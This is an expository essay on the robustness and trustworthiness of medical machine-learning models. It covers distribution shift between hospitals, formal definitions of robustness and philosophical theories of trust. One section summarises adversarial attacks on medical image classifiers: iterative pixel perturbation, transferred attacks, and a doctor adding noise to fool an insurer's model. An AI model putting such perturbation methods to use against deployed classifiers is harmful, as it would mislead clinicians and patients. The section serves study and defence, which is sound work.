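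Results for retinal images have also varied between sites. Zech and colleagues cite a large study by Ting and colleagues in which the AUC for detecting eye disease ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across outside hospital systems. Even the lowest AUC was higher than any the single-hospital pneumonia models achieved at their own hospitals, but the tasks are too different for this comparison to show much.

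Models sometimes score higher on data from a new setting. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* describes a pneumonia model for children that its developers trained on images from a research project called PERCH and then tested on a separate set from the World Health Organization. Its AUCs were 5–11% higher on the WHO images. The developers traced the improvement to the labels. Human readers had agreed with one another about a larger share of the WHO images. When readers disagree about an X-ray, the official label is partly a matter of luck, and even an excellent model will get some of these cases wrong. The WHO set had fewer of them, so the model scored higher without having become better at finding pneumonia.

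## What robustness means

It isn't obvious which of the models in the last section were robust. The children's pneumonia model scored higher on the World Health Organization's images than on its own test set. The Thai retinal system was accurate on the photographs it accepted but rejected many. Researchers also use the word inconsistently. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 records to find which kinds of robustness the field studies, and describes the robustness of medical models as ambiguous and often overlooked. An international standard that the EU has adopted defines robustness, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, but no useful model could do this.

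### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote's definition (2023) is easier to apply because it has four blanks to fill in. The target is whatever should stay stable, such as the model's accuracy. The modifier is whatever changes, such as the deployment distribution. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is the largest acceptable change in the target. A target is robust to a modifier if no intervention on the modifier within the domain changes the target by more than the tolerance:

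for all m in D: d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α

T is the target under the original conditions, M is the modifier and D is the domain. The notation do(M) = m comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and means that someone sets the modifier to the value m and lets the effects follow, so T | do(M) = m is the target after that intervention. The function d measures the distance between the two values of the target, and α is the tolerance, which is zero or positive.

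Suppose Hospital B wants to know whether the pneumonia model will stay accurate there. The target is accuracy, which is 90% at Hospital A, and the modifier is the deployment distribution. Hospital B sets the domain as every prevalence from 2% to 20%, with the mix of images for each label held fixed, and the tolerance as five percentage points. Because the model's sensitivity and specificity are equal, its accuracy stays at 90% across this range, so it is robust.

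Now suppose the target is the share of positive results that are correct. This share falls 53 points, from 69% at Hospital A to 16% at Hospital B, so it is not robust. With a tolerance of ten points, it would be robust if the domain included only prevalences between 14% and 29%.

The reference to interventions matters because two hospitals usually differ in several ways at once. Both the patients and the definition of sepsis changed between Epic's own tests of its sepsis model and the Michigan study. An intervention on the mix of patients would leave the definition of sepsis unchanged. The intervention can be hypothetical, because the definition of robustness concerns what would happen to the target if someone carried it out. For example, one can calculate what the model's accuracy would be at 2% prevalence.

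Taken literally, the formula treats a large improvement as a failure of robustness. If accuracy rises from 92% to almost 95% after the move to Hospital B, it isn't robust at a tolerance of two points. Grote and colleagues restate the definition in terms of an acceptable loss of accuracy, which is probably what a hospital cares about. The formula matches this version if the user chooses a measure d that ignores gains.

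### A model that always returns "healthy"

The simplest way to make a model's output stable is to make it ignore the input. Consider a model that labels every X-ray "healthy".

| Possible target | At 20% prevalence | At 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Label for any given X-ray | Healthy | Healthy |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 0% |
| Specificity | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 98% |

The label, sensitivity and specificity are perfectly robust to a change in prevalence, but accuracy varies by 18 points. Calling the model robust or not robust is meaningless until someone names a target and a modifier. Even then, robustness isn't necessarily good, since this model's sensitivity is robust but stays at zero.

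Freiesleben and Grote anticipate part of this problem. They call robustness trivial when the modifier has no effect on the target, and they think it is worth analysing only in models that already perform well under training conditions. These are conditions for using the definition sensibly, but the formula includes neither. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) includes a similar condition in its definition, which limits how much a cost may vary and also caps the cost itself. If the cost is the share of pneumonia cases missed and the cap is 15%, the always-healthy model fails everywhere because it misses every case, while the original model misses 10% and passes.

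Some versions of the always-healthy model are harder to spot. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined how language models respond to users who express scepticism about science. Two of the models, Qwen and Mistral, held steady under this pressure. Qwen's internal representations encoded the scepticism, and its replies countered it. Mistral's never clearly encoded it, and the model stopped holding steady when the pressure continued or the subject changed. A test that recorded only whether the answers changed would have given both models the same result.

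### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for the one that maximised the network's error. The same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples.

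A common rule is that no pixel in an image may change by more than a set amount, ε. This is written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) used values of ε from 2/255, where the change is nearly invisible, to 32/255, where it is plain to see.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues attacked three medical models, including one that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Their method calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error. It changes every pixel slightly in the harmful direction, pulls back any that have moved past a set limit, ε, and repeats the process. After 20 rounds with ε = 0.02, the chest X-ray model's accuracy had fallen from 94.9% to 0%, although the images looked unchanged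 to people. The model's average confidence in its answers was 100%.

That attack required full access to the model. When the researchers instead designed the changes on a separate model with the same architecture and transferred them, accuracy was 15.1%. Under the transferred attack, accuracy was 37.9% for a skin-lesion model and 0.01% for a retinal model.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes neural networks' vulnerability to small, deliberate input changes to the largely linear way they process their inputs. Suppose a toy model multiplies each pixel of a 224 × 224 image by either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports pneumonia if the total is above zero. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.02 raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the rest. Each change adds only 0.0002 to the total, but there are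 50,176 pixels, so the total rises by about 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.045.

Another explanation, which Grote and colleagues describe as the predominant view, is that networks pick up patterns that help predict the label but that people cannot see, and that attackers exploit these patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) complicates this view. Averaging the perturbations from many networks brought out shapes that people could recognise, including a frog, so people can in principle see at least some of what changes a network's prediction. The study doesn't rule out other causes, and the explanations could all be partly right.

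The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), chest X-ray models became more resistant as the share of these examples rose, but even a share of 75% did not restore performance to its level on clean images. Attacks produced by an image generator were the hardest to resist.

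A new scanner is unlikely to produce an attacker's pattern by accident, because many small changes would have to occur in the right combination. The danger is greater where someone has a motive. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for surgery only if a model confirms the diagnosis, and a doctor who adds noise to borderline images to get that confirmation. Expert reviewers would struggle to catch this, since they might disagree about borderline cases anyway.

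### One definition for different kinds of stability

Freiesleben and Grote's scheme treats an attack as another change in the deployment distribution. An attack differs from a change of season or scanner in its domain. The same four-part scheme also covers targets other than accuracy and shifts that the model causes.

| Case | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shift | Accuracy | Deployment distribution | Prevalence from 2% to 20% | 5 points |
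| Adversarial examples | Accuracy | Deployment distribution | Any alteration of the X-rays by at most ε per pixel | 5 points |
| Model-induced shift | Accuracy | Deployment distribution | Patient populations that could result from using the model for triage | 5 points |
| Stable explanation | Heat map of the pixels that influenced the verdict | The X-ray's pixels | Faint random noise | A slight movement of the highlighted area |

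Explanations test the scheme well because their stability can be desirable under one modifier and undesirable under another. Freiesleben and Grote cite findings that heat maps can change considerably when someone adds faint noise to the image, which is a defect if the noise didn't change how the model reached its prediction. They also cite a finding that some heat maps barely depend on the details of the model. This kind of robustness is undesirable because a heat map that looks much the same for two different models can't explain much about either.

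The scheme also helps describe the Thai retinal system. The system may well have been robust to the clinics' poor lighting if the target is accuracy on the photographs it accepts, but it was not robust if the target is the share of patients who leave with a usable result.

### Local and global robustness

Accuracy is an average over many cases, but a doctor reading one X-ray may want to know whether the model's label for that X-ray is stable. A model's behaviour on one input is locally robust if the model behaves the same way on every relevantly similar input. If the model labels an X-ray "pneumonia", for example, the label is locally robust when every sufficiently similar X-ray gets it too. In the four-part scheme, the target is the label, the modifier is the X-ray, the domain is the set of similar X-rays and the tolerance is zero.

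*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) assumes that trustworthy behaviour has to be robust. It notes that a common way to make "relevantly similar" precise is to fix a distance and count every input within it as similar. The logic of robust classification in *Robust Classification in ML* (Pichler and Tagliaferri, 2026) requires only that the label hold throughout some neighbourhood of the input, which may be very small.

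A behaviour is globally robust if it is locally robust at every realistic input where the model shows it. For example, if the model labels 10,000 realistic X-rays "pneumonia" and one of them has a close neighbour that it labels "healthy", the behaviour isn't globally robust, even if the labels of the other 9,999 are stable.

Neither local nor global robustness requires a model's diagnoses to be correct. A model can be locally robust and wrong, and the model that always answers "healthy" is globally robust. High accuracy doesn't guarantee local robustness either. The attack on the chest X-ray model reduced its accuracy from an average of 94.9% to 0%, so practically every test image that the model had classified correctly had a near neighbour that it misclassified.

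### How robustness differs from its neighbours

Robustness already had a meaning in philosophy of science, where robustness analysis usually compares several models of the same thing. Scientists check whether models with different assumptions predict the same result, then look for what the models share that could explain it. For example, many climate models include greenhouse gases as a cause of warming, and their agreement supports the causal claim. Machine learning developers normally take one model and vary the data. Freiesleben and Grote observe that when developers have several good models, they tend to merge them instead of asking what the models have in common.

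D'Amour and colleagues' retraining experiments come closer to the scientists' method. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the random seed was the modifier, and performance under stress was not robust to it. But agreement between the retrained models would not have shown that they were right, because ten models trained on Hospital A's X-rays could all learn to rely on the metal token.

Generalisation, in its usual statistical sense, is good performance on new cases from the training distribution. It can't replace robustness because it involves no change in the environment. Freiesleben and Grote call it necessary for robustness but not sufficient. On their formula alone it isn't necessary, because a model that guesses by tossing a coin is 50% accurate at every prevalence, so its accuracy is perfectly robust. Their point is better taken as advice to check first that the model has some performance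 worth preserving. Some researchers use the phrase "out of distribution" generalisation instead, but it doesn't specify which distributions count or how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

Extrapolation means making predictions outside the region that the training data cover. Researchers disagree about how to draw the boundary of this region, since the training data are only scattered points. As Freiesleben and Grote use the term, extrapolation also requires the relation between inputs and labels to stay the same. This makes extrapolation at most one kind of robustness problem, because robustness also covers shifts that change the relation. For example, Hospital B can ask whether accuracy is robust to a prevalence shift, which usually changes it.

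Robustness differs more sharply from uncertainty estimation, which weights scenarios by their probability. For accuracy to be robust, it must stay within the tolerance in every scenario in the domain, however unlikely. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a model will be 90% accurate at Hospital B and a 1% chance that an odd scanner setting will reduce this to 50%. The expected accuracy is still 89.6%, but if the odd setting is in the domain, accuracy isn't robust at a tolerance of five points. Freiesleben and Grote think robustness is more useful for judging a model as a whole, partly because nobody can assign sensible probabilities to all the distributions it might encounter. For a single patient, they prefer an uncertainty estimate, which can prompt a doctor to disregard a doubtful prediction.

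Reliability is broader than any of these. Grote and colleagues use the term for the general question of when people are entitled to rely on a model, and treat robustness as one part of the answer. Other parts include how doctors combine the model's output with their own judgement and whether anyone can inspect how the model produces that output. In an approach called computational reliabilism, testing under varied conditions is one of four safeguards, alongside formal checks of the model, its track record in use and expert judgement.

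### Whether the definition is too permissive

Almost any model can qualify as robust, because the user chooses the domain and the tolerance. The share of positives that were correct fell by 53 percentage points between Hospital A and Hospital B, but a vendor could still call the model robust by setting the tolerance at 55 points or by leaving Hospital B's prevalence out of the domain.

Freiesleben and Grote leave these choices open on purpose. They argue that a domain including every possible distribution would make little sense, because any model does worse on some of them. Different users also have different worries. The makers of a self-driving car have to consider attackers, whereas an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus is more concerned that the forecast will change people's behaviour. No fixed tolerance would suit everyone either, because a model that supports clinical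 decisions needs a stricter one than a filter for emails from fraudulent publishers.

This seems right as a defence of the definition, but it doesn't make a vendor's claim of robustness informative. Grote and colleagues narrow the choice a little by tying the domain to the changes one can reasonably expect and the tolerance to how serious errors would be. Learning theorists have studied a related problem, in which the user is unsure exactly which changes to guard against. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) calls the allowance for this uncertainty "tolerance". This is a different sense of the word, because in Freiesleben and Grote's scheme the uncertainty would concern the domain.

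Tamponi and colleagues build on the same definition. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but specifies no metrics or thresholds, and they worry that providers may choose their own arbitrarily. They propose general standards for the shared vocabulary and separate standards for each field that would identify the relevant changes. For a model that reads CT scans, these might include changes in the scanner, the patient's size and the radiation dose.

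A standard like that would prevent a vendor from choosing the domain after seeing the results and would let Hospital B compare two products on the same terms. But Hospital B would still need to know whether its own patients and scanners fall within the domain, and the definition provides no way to find out.

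## What trustworthiness means, and whether it requires robustness

Hospital B wants to know whether its doctors may rely on the pneumonia model. The answer presumably depends partly on robustness, but how much depends on what trustworthiness means. European policy treats robustness as one of several requirements for trustworthiness. Philosophers mostly ask the narrower question of when a person may believe a model's output, and they disagree about whether high accuracy is enough.

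### Lawful, ethical and robust

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, require AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. The AI Standards Hub's page on the guidelines describes each property as necessary but not sufficient for trustworthiness. The guidelines' more detailed requirements cover matters such as human oversight, privacy, fairness and redress.

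The argument for such a broad standard is that people can have good reason not to trust an accurate model. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, mentions an algorithm designed to maximise a hospital's profit that happens to give reliable diagnoses. Patients could reasonably object to it even if every diagnosis were right. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) also proposes a broad standard, under which AI systems that supply people with knowledge should be competent, falsifiable and virtuous in their behaviour.

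The expert group, as quoted by PANELFIT, a European data-protection project, says robust systems should "reliably behave as intended", including when their operating environment changes or when they encounter people or machines that act as adversaries. CSER, a Cambridge research centre, advised the group that a bridge is trustworthy only if it is reliable, resilient to attack and safe. That seems right, but it leaves open how much a bridge has to withstand. Engineers build bridges for particular loads, and a bridge with a posted weight limit can be trustworthy.

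### Reliability in the context of use

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, start from the problem that a computer simulation runs through far more steps than anyone could check. This makes it "epistemically opaque", a phrase they take from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. If people were justified in believing a result only after surveying every step that led to it, nobody would be justified in believing the results of most simulations. Deep neural networks raise the same problem.

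Durán and Formanek's solution, computational reliabilism, adapts process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made today's by luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends computational reliabilism from simulations to machine learning.

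On this account, a doctor at Hospital B would be justified in believing a positive result if the model is reliable there. The model's test score at Hospital A wouldn't settle whether it is. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) specifies that the process must tend to give true outputs "in the relevant circumstances", and that its reliability gives users only defeasible reasons, which other evidence can override.

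Standard reliabilism doesn't require the doctor to have any reason to think the model is reliable, as long as it is. Durán and Formanek find this too lax for science, because it can't explain why scientists validate anything. They require anyone who calls a method reliable to give reasons, and those reasons must also come from reliable methods. They name four sources of such reasons. They consider formal checks and comparison with data relatively strong, and expert opinion on its own rather weak, since it can be idiosyncratic. Each reason needs support from a further reliable method, and they admit they can't say where the chain ends.

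Robustness appears on their list, but in the older sense of agreement between differently built models. Their example is a pair of epidemic simulations, one of which represents the people of Italy individually. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises a later list by Durán, which includes the "technical robustness" of an algorithm's design, implementation and maintenance. In both lists, robustness is evidence that a model is reliable, not part of what reliability means.

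Grote and colleagues worry that the account presupposes what it is meant to provide. Track records and expert endorsement are useful where a field already has settled standards for using a model, but new models tend to disrupt those standards. People disagree, for instance, about how much judges should rely on algorithmic risk scores. The worry applies to Hospital B, whose doctors have no local track record for the model and no experience of when to overrule it.

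### Vandenburgh's argument that trust requires knowledge

Vandenburgh thinks that reliability, even in the right context, is too low a standard for trustworthiness. He argues that a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. His argument has five premises.

1. To trust a model is to treat its output as sufficient for belief, with no further inquiry.
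2. A model is trustworthy only if its users can appropriately believe its outputs on that basis.
3. It is appropriate to believe something only if one knows it.
4. A justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, so a correct output from a reliable model can too.
5. Knowledge requires safety, which means that the belief could not easily have been false.

The first three premises imply that trustworthiness requires users to be in a position to know. The fourth explains why this is a higher standard than reliability, and the fifth gives a way to test whether it is met.

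The fourth premise comes from Edmund Gettier's work in 1963. In a standard example, someone looks at a stopped clock that reads 8:14 and believes it is 8:14, which happens to be true. The belief is justified because clocks are normally good evidence of the time, but the person doesn't know the time. Vandenburgh compares this with a Covid detector that relies partly on the empty space above a patient's shoulders, one of the shortcuts that DeGrave and colleagues found. The detector's result may be correct, but partly because of how the patient happened to stand.

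He points out that the comparison isn't exact. The person reading the clock uses a good method and has bad luck with this clock, while the Covid detector's method itself relies on luck. He therefore adds a second comparison, with merely statistical evidence. Suppose the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in a city, and a bus causes a crash. Anyone who blames Blue Bus for such crashes will usually be right, but a court shouldn't hold the company liable on the 80% figure alone, because that figure has no direct connection to this particular crash.

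A model can be right in much the same way. The always-healthy model is 98% accurate when 2% of patients are ill, although it gives the same output whether or not a patient is ill. Models that rely on shortcuts, such as the metal token, may also offer only statistical evidence.

The Blue Bus case also supports the third premise. The court shouldn't stop looking for witnesses, and it shouldn't punish the company. A common explanation is that people need knowledge before they close an inquiry or act on its result. Other explanations are possible, and reliabilists will probably resist this premise most.

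### The safety condition

Philosophers usually state the safety condition in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things could have been. A belief is safe if it is true in every nearby world in which the person still holds it. The belief about the stopped clock is unsafe because the person could easily have looked at 8:15, when the clock would still have read 8:14. Similarly, a model's output is safe if it is true in every nearby world in which the model gives that same output.

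Vandenburgh gives two examples to show why "nearby" cannot be defined as a small difference in pixels. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, the world would have been almost the same, but a large share of the pixels would have changed. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, the model would receive the same pixels as it would from the Covid patient, although the two worlds would differ a great deal.

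Safety is useful for detecting shortcuts. Suppose a model correctly identifies a gull photographed over water. To test whether it relied on the water, researchers can replace the gull with a warbler and keep the background the same. If the model still reports a gull, its original answer was unsafe, even if the model is highly accurate because gulls are nearly always over water in practice.

But a model can give safe answers while using an irrelevant feature. In Vandenburgh's example, a model must report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant value y, also 0 or 1, calculates z = x + 0.3xy, and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. The model is always right, because z is 0 when x is 0 and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, yet an accurate explanation of its calculation would mention y. A strange-looking heat map is therefore a reason to test a model further, but not proof that its answers are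 unsafe.

### A Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid

A model can also become unsafe because of where people use it. Vandenburgh imagines a detector that distinguishes Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS for Covid. The mistake hardly matters where SARS is very rare, but he argues that where SARS is fairly common, all the model's Covid diagnoses are unsafe, including the correct ones.

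Suppose the model flags every patient with Covid or SARS and nobody else. Of every 200 patients it flags at Hospital A, 199 have Covid and one has SARS. At Hospital B, 160 have Covid and 40 have SARS. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is nearby if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. He doesn't specify one, so this example uses 5%. At Hospital A, a flagged patient has a 0.5% chance of having SARS, so SARS is a remote possibility. At Hospital B the chance is 20%, so SARS is a nearby possibility, and a doctor can't know from the model's output that a flagged patient has Covid, even if the patient does.

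Goldman's fake-barn example has the same structure. A man drives through an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes that it is a barn. His eyesight is good, and his belief is true and held for the right reason, since he is looking at a barn. But he could easily have looked at a fake and believed the same thing, so many philosophers, though not all, conclude that he doesn't know it is a barn. If the analogy holds, trustworthiness depends on where a model is used, and the same detector could be trustworthy at Hospital A but not at Hospital B.

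However, the threshold can miss frequent errors when they are spread across many illnesses. Suppose the 40 patients whom the model wrongly flags at Hospital B have 40 different rare illnesses instead of SARS. Each illness then has a probability of 0.5%, so none of them counts as nearby on its own, yet the model is wrong just as often. Grouping them as "something other than Covid", with a probability of 20%, would solve this, but it would turn the threshold into a limit on the share of positive results that are wrong, a share that a reliabilist would measure anyway.

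### How a reliabilist can reply

A reliabilist can accept Vandenburgh's verdict on the SARS case without accepting his theory. Computational reliabilism is concerned with reliability in the context of use. At Hospital A, 99.5% of the detector's positive results are correct, compared with 80% at Hospital B. If 80% is too low for the decision at hand, Hospital B shouldn't trust them. Grote and colleagues describe an even more local version of reliabilism, by Buijsman. It evaluates reliability only over circumstances similar to the actual input, provided the range is wide enough to rule out an accidental match between input and output. This brings reliabilism close to the safety condition.

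The gull is a better test because the two accounts differ on it. If gulls are almost always over water wherever people use the model, the model is reliable there but unsafe. Vandenburgh attributes to Mishra the view that a strange explanation of a model's output matters only if it leads to errors in practice. Vandenburgh disagrees, arguing that people can reasonably object to decisions about them that rest on the wrong features. This is plausible for a loan or a prison sentence, but it is less clear that a patient with a correct diagnosis has the same complaint. Hospitals also have reason to avoid shortcuts because they can seldom be sure that the correlation will last, but a reliabilist can accept that reason too.

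Reliabilists can also reject the premise that people should believe or act only on what they know. In the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues, 25% of the model's positive results at Emory were correct. A doctor who sees such an alert doesn't know that the patient has sepsis, but she may still be right to start antibiotics, since missing a case can be fatal. Vandenburgh can answer that the doctor isn't trusting the model in his sense, because she treats its output as one factor in her decision and not as sufficient for belief. This answer saves his argument but narrows its scope, because a hospital could find a model untrustworthy in his sense and still have good reason to use it.

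### Pritchard on generative AI

Pritchard (2026) also argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that trust requires safety, but he starts from what trust is, distinguishing trust in people from trust in objects. Both involve reliance, but a person who lets us down betrays our trust, while a car that won't start only disappoints us.

Pritchard thinks an informant deserves personal trust only if she believes what she says. He borrows Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on what she tells them, but he thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out she didn't believe it. On his account, generative AI doesn't understand its own outputs, so it can't believe them and, like a thermometer, isn't a candidate for personal trust.

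Trust in objects remains possible, and Pritchard argues that it requires the desired outcome to be safe, meaning that it couldn't easily fail to happen. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but very nearly fails on every jump. He thinks nobody should trust it, despite its reliability. Skydivers carry a second parachute, which he takes to show that they want this kind of safety.

A reliabilist would answer this example by saying that a 1% failure rate is terrible for a parachute. If the second parachute also fails 1% of the time, independently of the first, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. That added reliability is enough to explain why people carry two.

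Pritchard's lottery example is harder to dismiss. A woman who concludes from the long odds in a national lottery that her ticket has lost is almost certainly right. But she doesn't know that it has lost until she reads the result in a newspaper, even though the chance of a misprint may well be higher than her chance of winning. Pritchard's explanation is that she could easily have won, since only a few balls needed to fall differently. The example is also a problem for Vandenburgh's threshold, which depends on how probable a change is rather than how small it is. Winning is far too improbable to count as nearby on that view, so the woman's belief would be safe even though she doesn't know the ticket has lost.

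Pritchard applies the condition to generative AI by considering hallucinations, which are false statements that a system presents as fact, sometimes with invented sources. When a user points out the error, the system usually concedes it at once. He takes this as a sign that the system is indifferent to truth, which Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". The system usually gives true answers because its training makes them the default, but it could easily have given false ones. Pritchard cites no error rates, because his argument depends on how the errors arise. Without those rates, it is hard to tell how easily a true answer could have been false in a particular use, such as summarising a document the user has supplied.

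The conclusion is narrower than the paper's title might suggest, since it covers only current generative AI and leaves open whether later systems could be trustworthy. People can also gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they check its output. Hospital B's classifier doesn't generate text, so the argument from hallucinations doesn't apply to it, but the premise that trust requires safety would apply.

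### Whether "trustworthy AI" is the wrong goal

Some philosophers think that AI ethics should stop using the concept of trustworthy AI. They argue that the goal is incoherent or irresponsible, depending on what trust means. If trust involves goodwill or a willingness to trust in return, it makes no sense to seek trustworthy software, because software is capable of neither. If trust is an unquestioning attitude, like a climber's towards a rope, people could trust software, but those who install a model that affects patients have no right to stop questioning it.

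A defender might reply that "trustworthy" here only means that the model's outputs justify belief, and that its error rate measures how far they do. The critics answer that the kind of error matters as well as the number. Humphreys imagined a man who recognises photographs of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally labels one a hippopotamus. Such mistakes would undermine confidence in his other answers. A medical equivalent might be a model that usually identifies brain diseases correctly but, because of some pattern doctors can't see, diagnoses a tumour as meningitis.

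Vandenburgh replies that strange errors aren't unique to machines. Mistaking papier-mâché for a barn is also strange, given what they are made of. What matters is how likely people are to encounter such errors. This seems right about whether a given verdict is safe, but it assumes that someone can estimate that likelihood, which is difficult when nobody can predict what the errors will look like.

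The objection is stronger against the word "trustworthy" than against the standards proposed under that name. Pritchard agrees that software can't earn personal trust, but he still sets a demanding test for relying on it. If Hospital B dropped the word from its purchasing rules, it would still have to decide when its doctors may rely on the model. The critics have a stronger case when they complain that European policy is unclear about whether people should trust the model or the institutions that regulate it, since someone can trust the institutions without trusting the model.

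### Two readings of "trustworthy implies robust"

Most of these accounts connect trustworthiness with robustness, but the claim that trustworthiness requires robustness is ambiguous. On a strong reading, a model that shows a trustworthy behaviour on one input must show it on every relevantly similar input. On a weak reading, the model must keep performing well under the shifts we can expect where people use it. Suppose an attacker could reverse the model's classification of an X-ray by changing a few pixels, but Hospital B has secured its systems so well that an attack is very unlikely. The model fails the strong requirement but may still meet the weak one.

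Vandenburgh defends only the weak reading, because human judgement fails the strong one too. A skilled liar can fool a careful listener, and a zookeeper could paint mules to look like zebras. These possibilities don't prevent people from learning through testimony or eyesight in normal circumstances, where such tricks are unlikely. He concludes that a model has to withstand only the attacks that are likely enough where people use it. A hospital can therefore protect itself by securing the images instead of changing the model. Attacks are among the shifts to expect where someone has both a motive and access, like the doctor in Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues' example who adds noise to get an insurer's approval.

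People know roughly when their eyes will mislead them, for instance in fog or at a magic show, but they have no comparable experience with neural networks. That is a good reason to be slow to conclude that a model meets the weak requirement, but it doesn't show that the strong one is necessary.

Hornischer uses the strong reading as a premise of his no-go theorem and cites the European expert group in support. The group's guidelines make robustness a condition of trustworthiness, but they don't require a model to behave identically on every similar input. According to the European Commission, their technical robustness requirement includes a fallback plan in case something goes wrong. Such a plan would have little purpose if a trustworthy system could never fail on an input close to one it handles well.

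Hornischer also compares his premise with the safety condition. He suggests that robustness helps to turn a model's behaviour into trustworthy behaviour, much as safety helps to turn belief into knowledge. The two conditions are different, however. For a verdict of "pneumonia" on one case, they require the following:

- **Strong robustness:** in every similar case, the model's verdict is "pneumonia".
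- **Safety:** in every similar case in which the model's verdict is "pneumonia", the patient has pneumonia.

A model can satisfy either condition without the other. If doctors define a disease by a cut-off in a blood test, a perfect model will correctly give different labels to two patients whose nearly identical results fall just either side of it. The model's verdicts are all safe, but those near the cut-off aren't robust in the strong sense. A model that labels every X-ray "healthy" is perfectly robust, but its verdict is unsafe wherever the patient could easily have been ill. These examples don't refute Hornischer, who presents the comparison as an analogy that needs more work. But someone who accepts the safety condition doesn't have to accept the strong reading.

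Computational reliabilism gives it even less support. A model that was 70% accurate at Hospital A and 95% accurate at Hospital B would be reliable at Hospital B, even though its accuracy differed widely between the two. Reliabilists have reason to care about shifts that happen during use, such as a change of season, but a model's high average accuracy over the year could hide poor accuracy in winter.

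Pritchard is harder to classify. He mentions that AI systems can fail when an image changes in ways that people can't see, and cites work by Su and colleagues. As Vandenburgh describes that work, they reversed an image classifier's verdict by altering a single pixel. Pritchard may mean that a verdict "could easily" have been wrong whenever so small a change would have made it wrong. His condition would then come close to the strong reading, although it would still concern only errors and not every change of verdict. If it also matters whether anyone is likely to alter the pixel, he agrees with Vandenburgh. The lottery example suggests the first interpretation, since he says that winning could easily happen even though it is very improbable.

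| Account | What trustworthiness requires | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group | Lawful, ethical and robust AI, with a fallback plan | Weak |
| Durán and Formanek | A high share of correct outputs in the context of use | Weak at most, with robustness as evidence of reliability |
| Vandenburgh | Users in a position to know that outputs are correct | Weak |
| Pritchard | An outcome that could not easily fail | Weak, or close to strong if any tiny change counts as easy |

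The weak reading is also ambiguous, since "to be expected" could refer to what people expect or to what is likely. Suppose a SARS outbreak has begun near Hospital B and nobody has noticed. The Covid detector is robust to every shift the staff expect, but SARS patients could easily turn up, so its verdicts are unsafe. Vandenburgh writes of the shifts "one expects to encounter", but his argument from safety depends on which errors could easily happen, whether or not anyone expects them. If "expected" means likely, Hospital B's doctors could stop gaining knowledge from the model's verdicts without any sign of the change.

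## Why data from one setting cannot guarantee performance in another

Before Hospital B's doctors rely on the pneumonia model, they would like a guarantee that it will perform well on their patients. Hospital A can supply labelled X-rays and test scores, and Hospital B can supply its own unlabelled scans. A short proof shows that even unlimited amounts of this data can't provide that guarantee without an assumption about how the two hospitals are related.

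### Two versions of Hospital B

Suppose the scanners at Hospital A and Hospital B can never produce the same image. Now imagine two versions of Hospital B, B₁ and B₂, that produce the same images with the same frequencies, but every image that comes from a pneumonia patient in B₁ comes from a healthy patient in B₂, and vice versa.

Any classifier gives each image one label, and that label is correct in exactly one of the two versions. Therefore:

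error in B₁ + error in B₂ = 1

A classifier that mislabels 10% of the images in B₁ mislabels 90% of those in B₂. For any classifier, at least one of the two error rates is 50% or higher.

Nobody can tell from the available data which version is real. Hospital A's labelled X-rays fit both versions, because none of them occurs at Hospital B. Hospital B's unlabelled X-rays are the same in both. A better training algorithm wouldn't help, because it would receive the same data in either version and have no basis for returning a different classifier. Assuming covariate shift wouldn't help either, because that assumption only constrains the labels of images that occur at both hospitals, and there are none.

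This argument does not apply to new patients at Hospital A, even though the model has never seen their X-rays either. The test images at Hospital A were also new to the model, and they came from the same distribution as the X-rays of that hospital's future patients. If the model were wrong about most new images there, it would almost certainly have scored poorly on the test. The test set contains no images from Hospital B's scanner, so the score does not provide the same evidence about performance at Hospital B.

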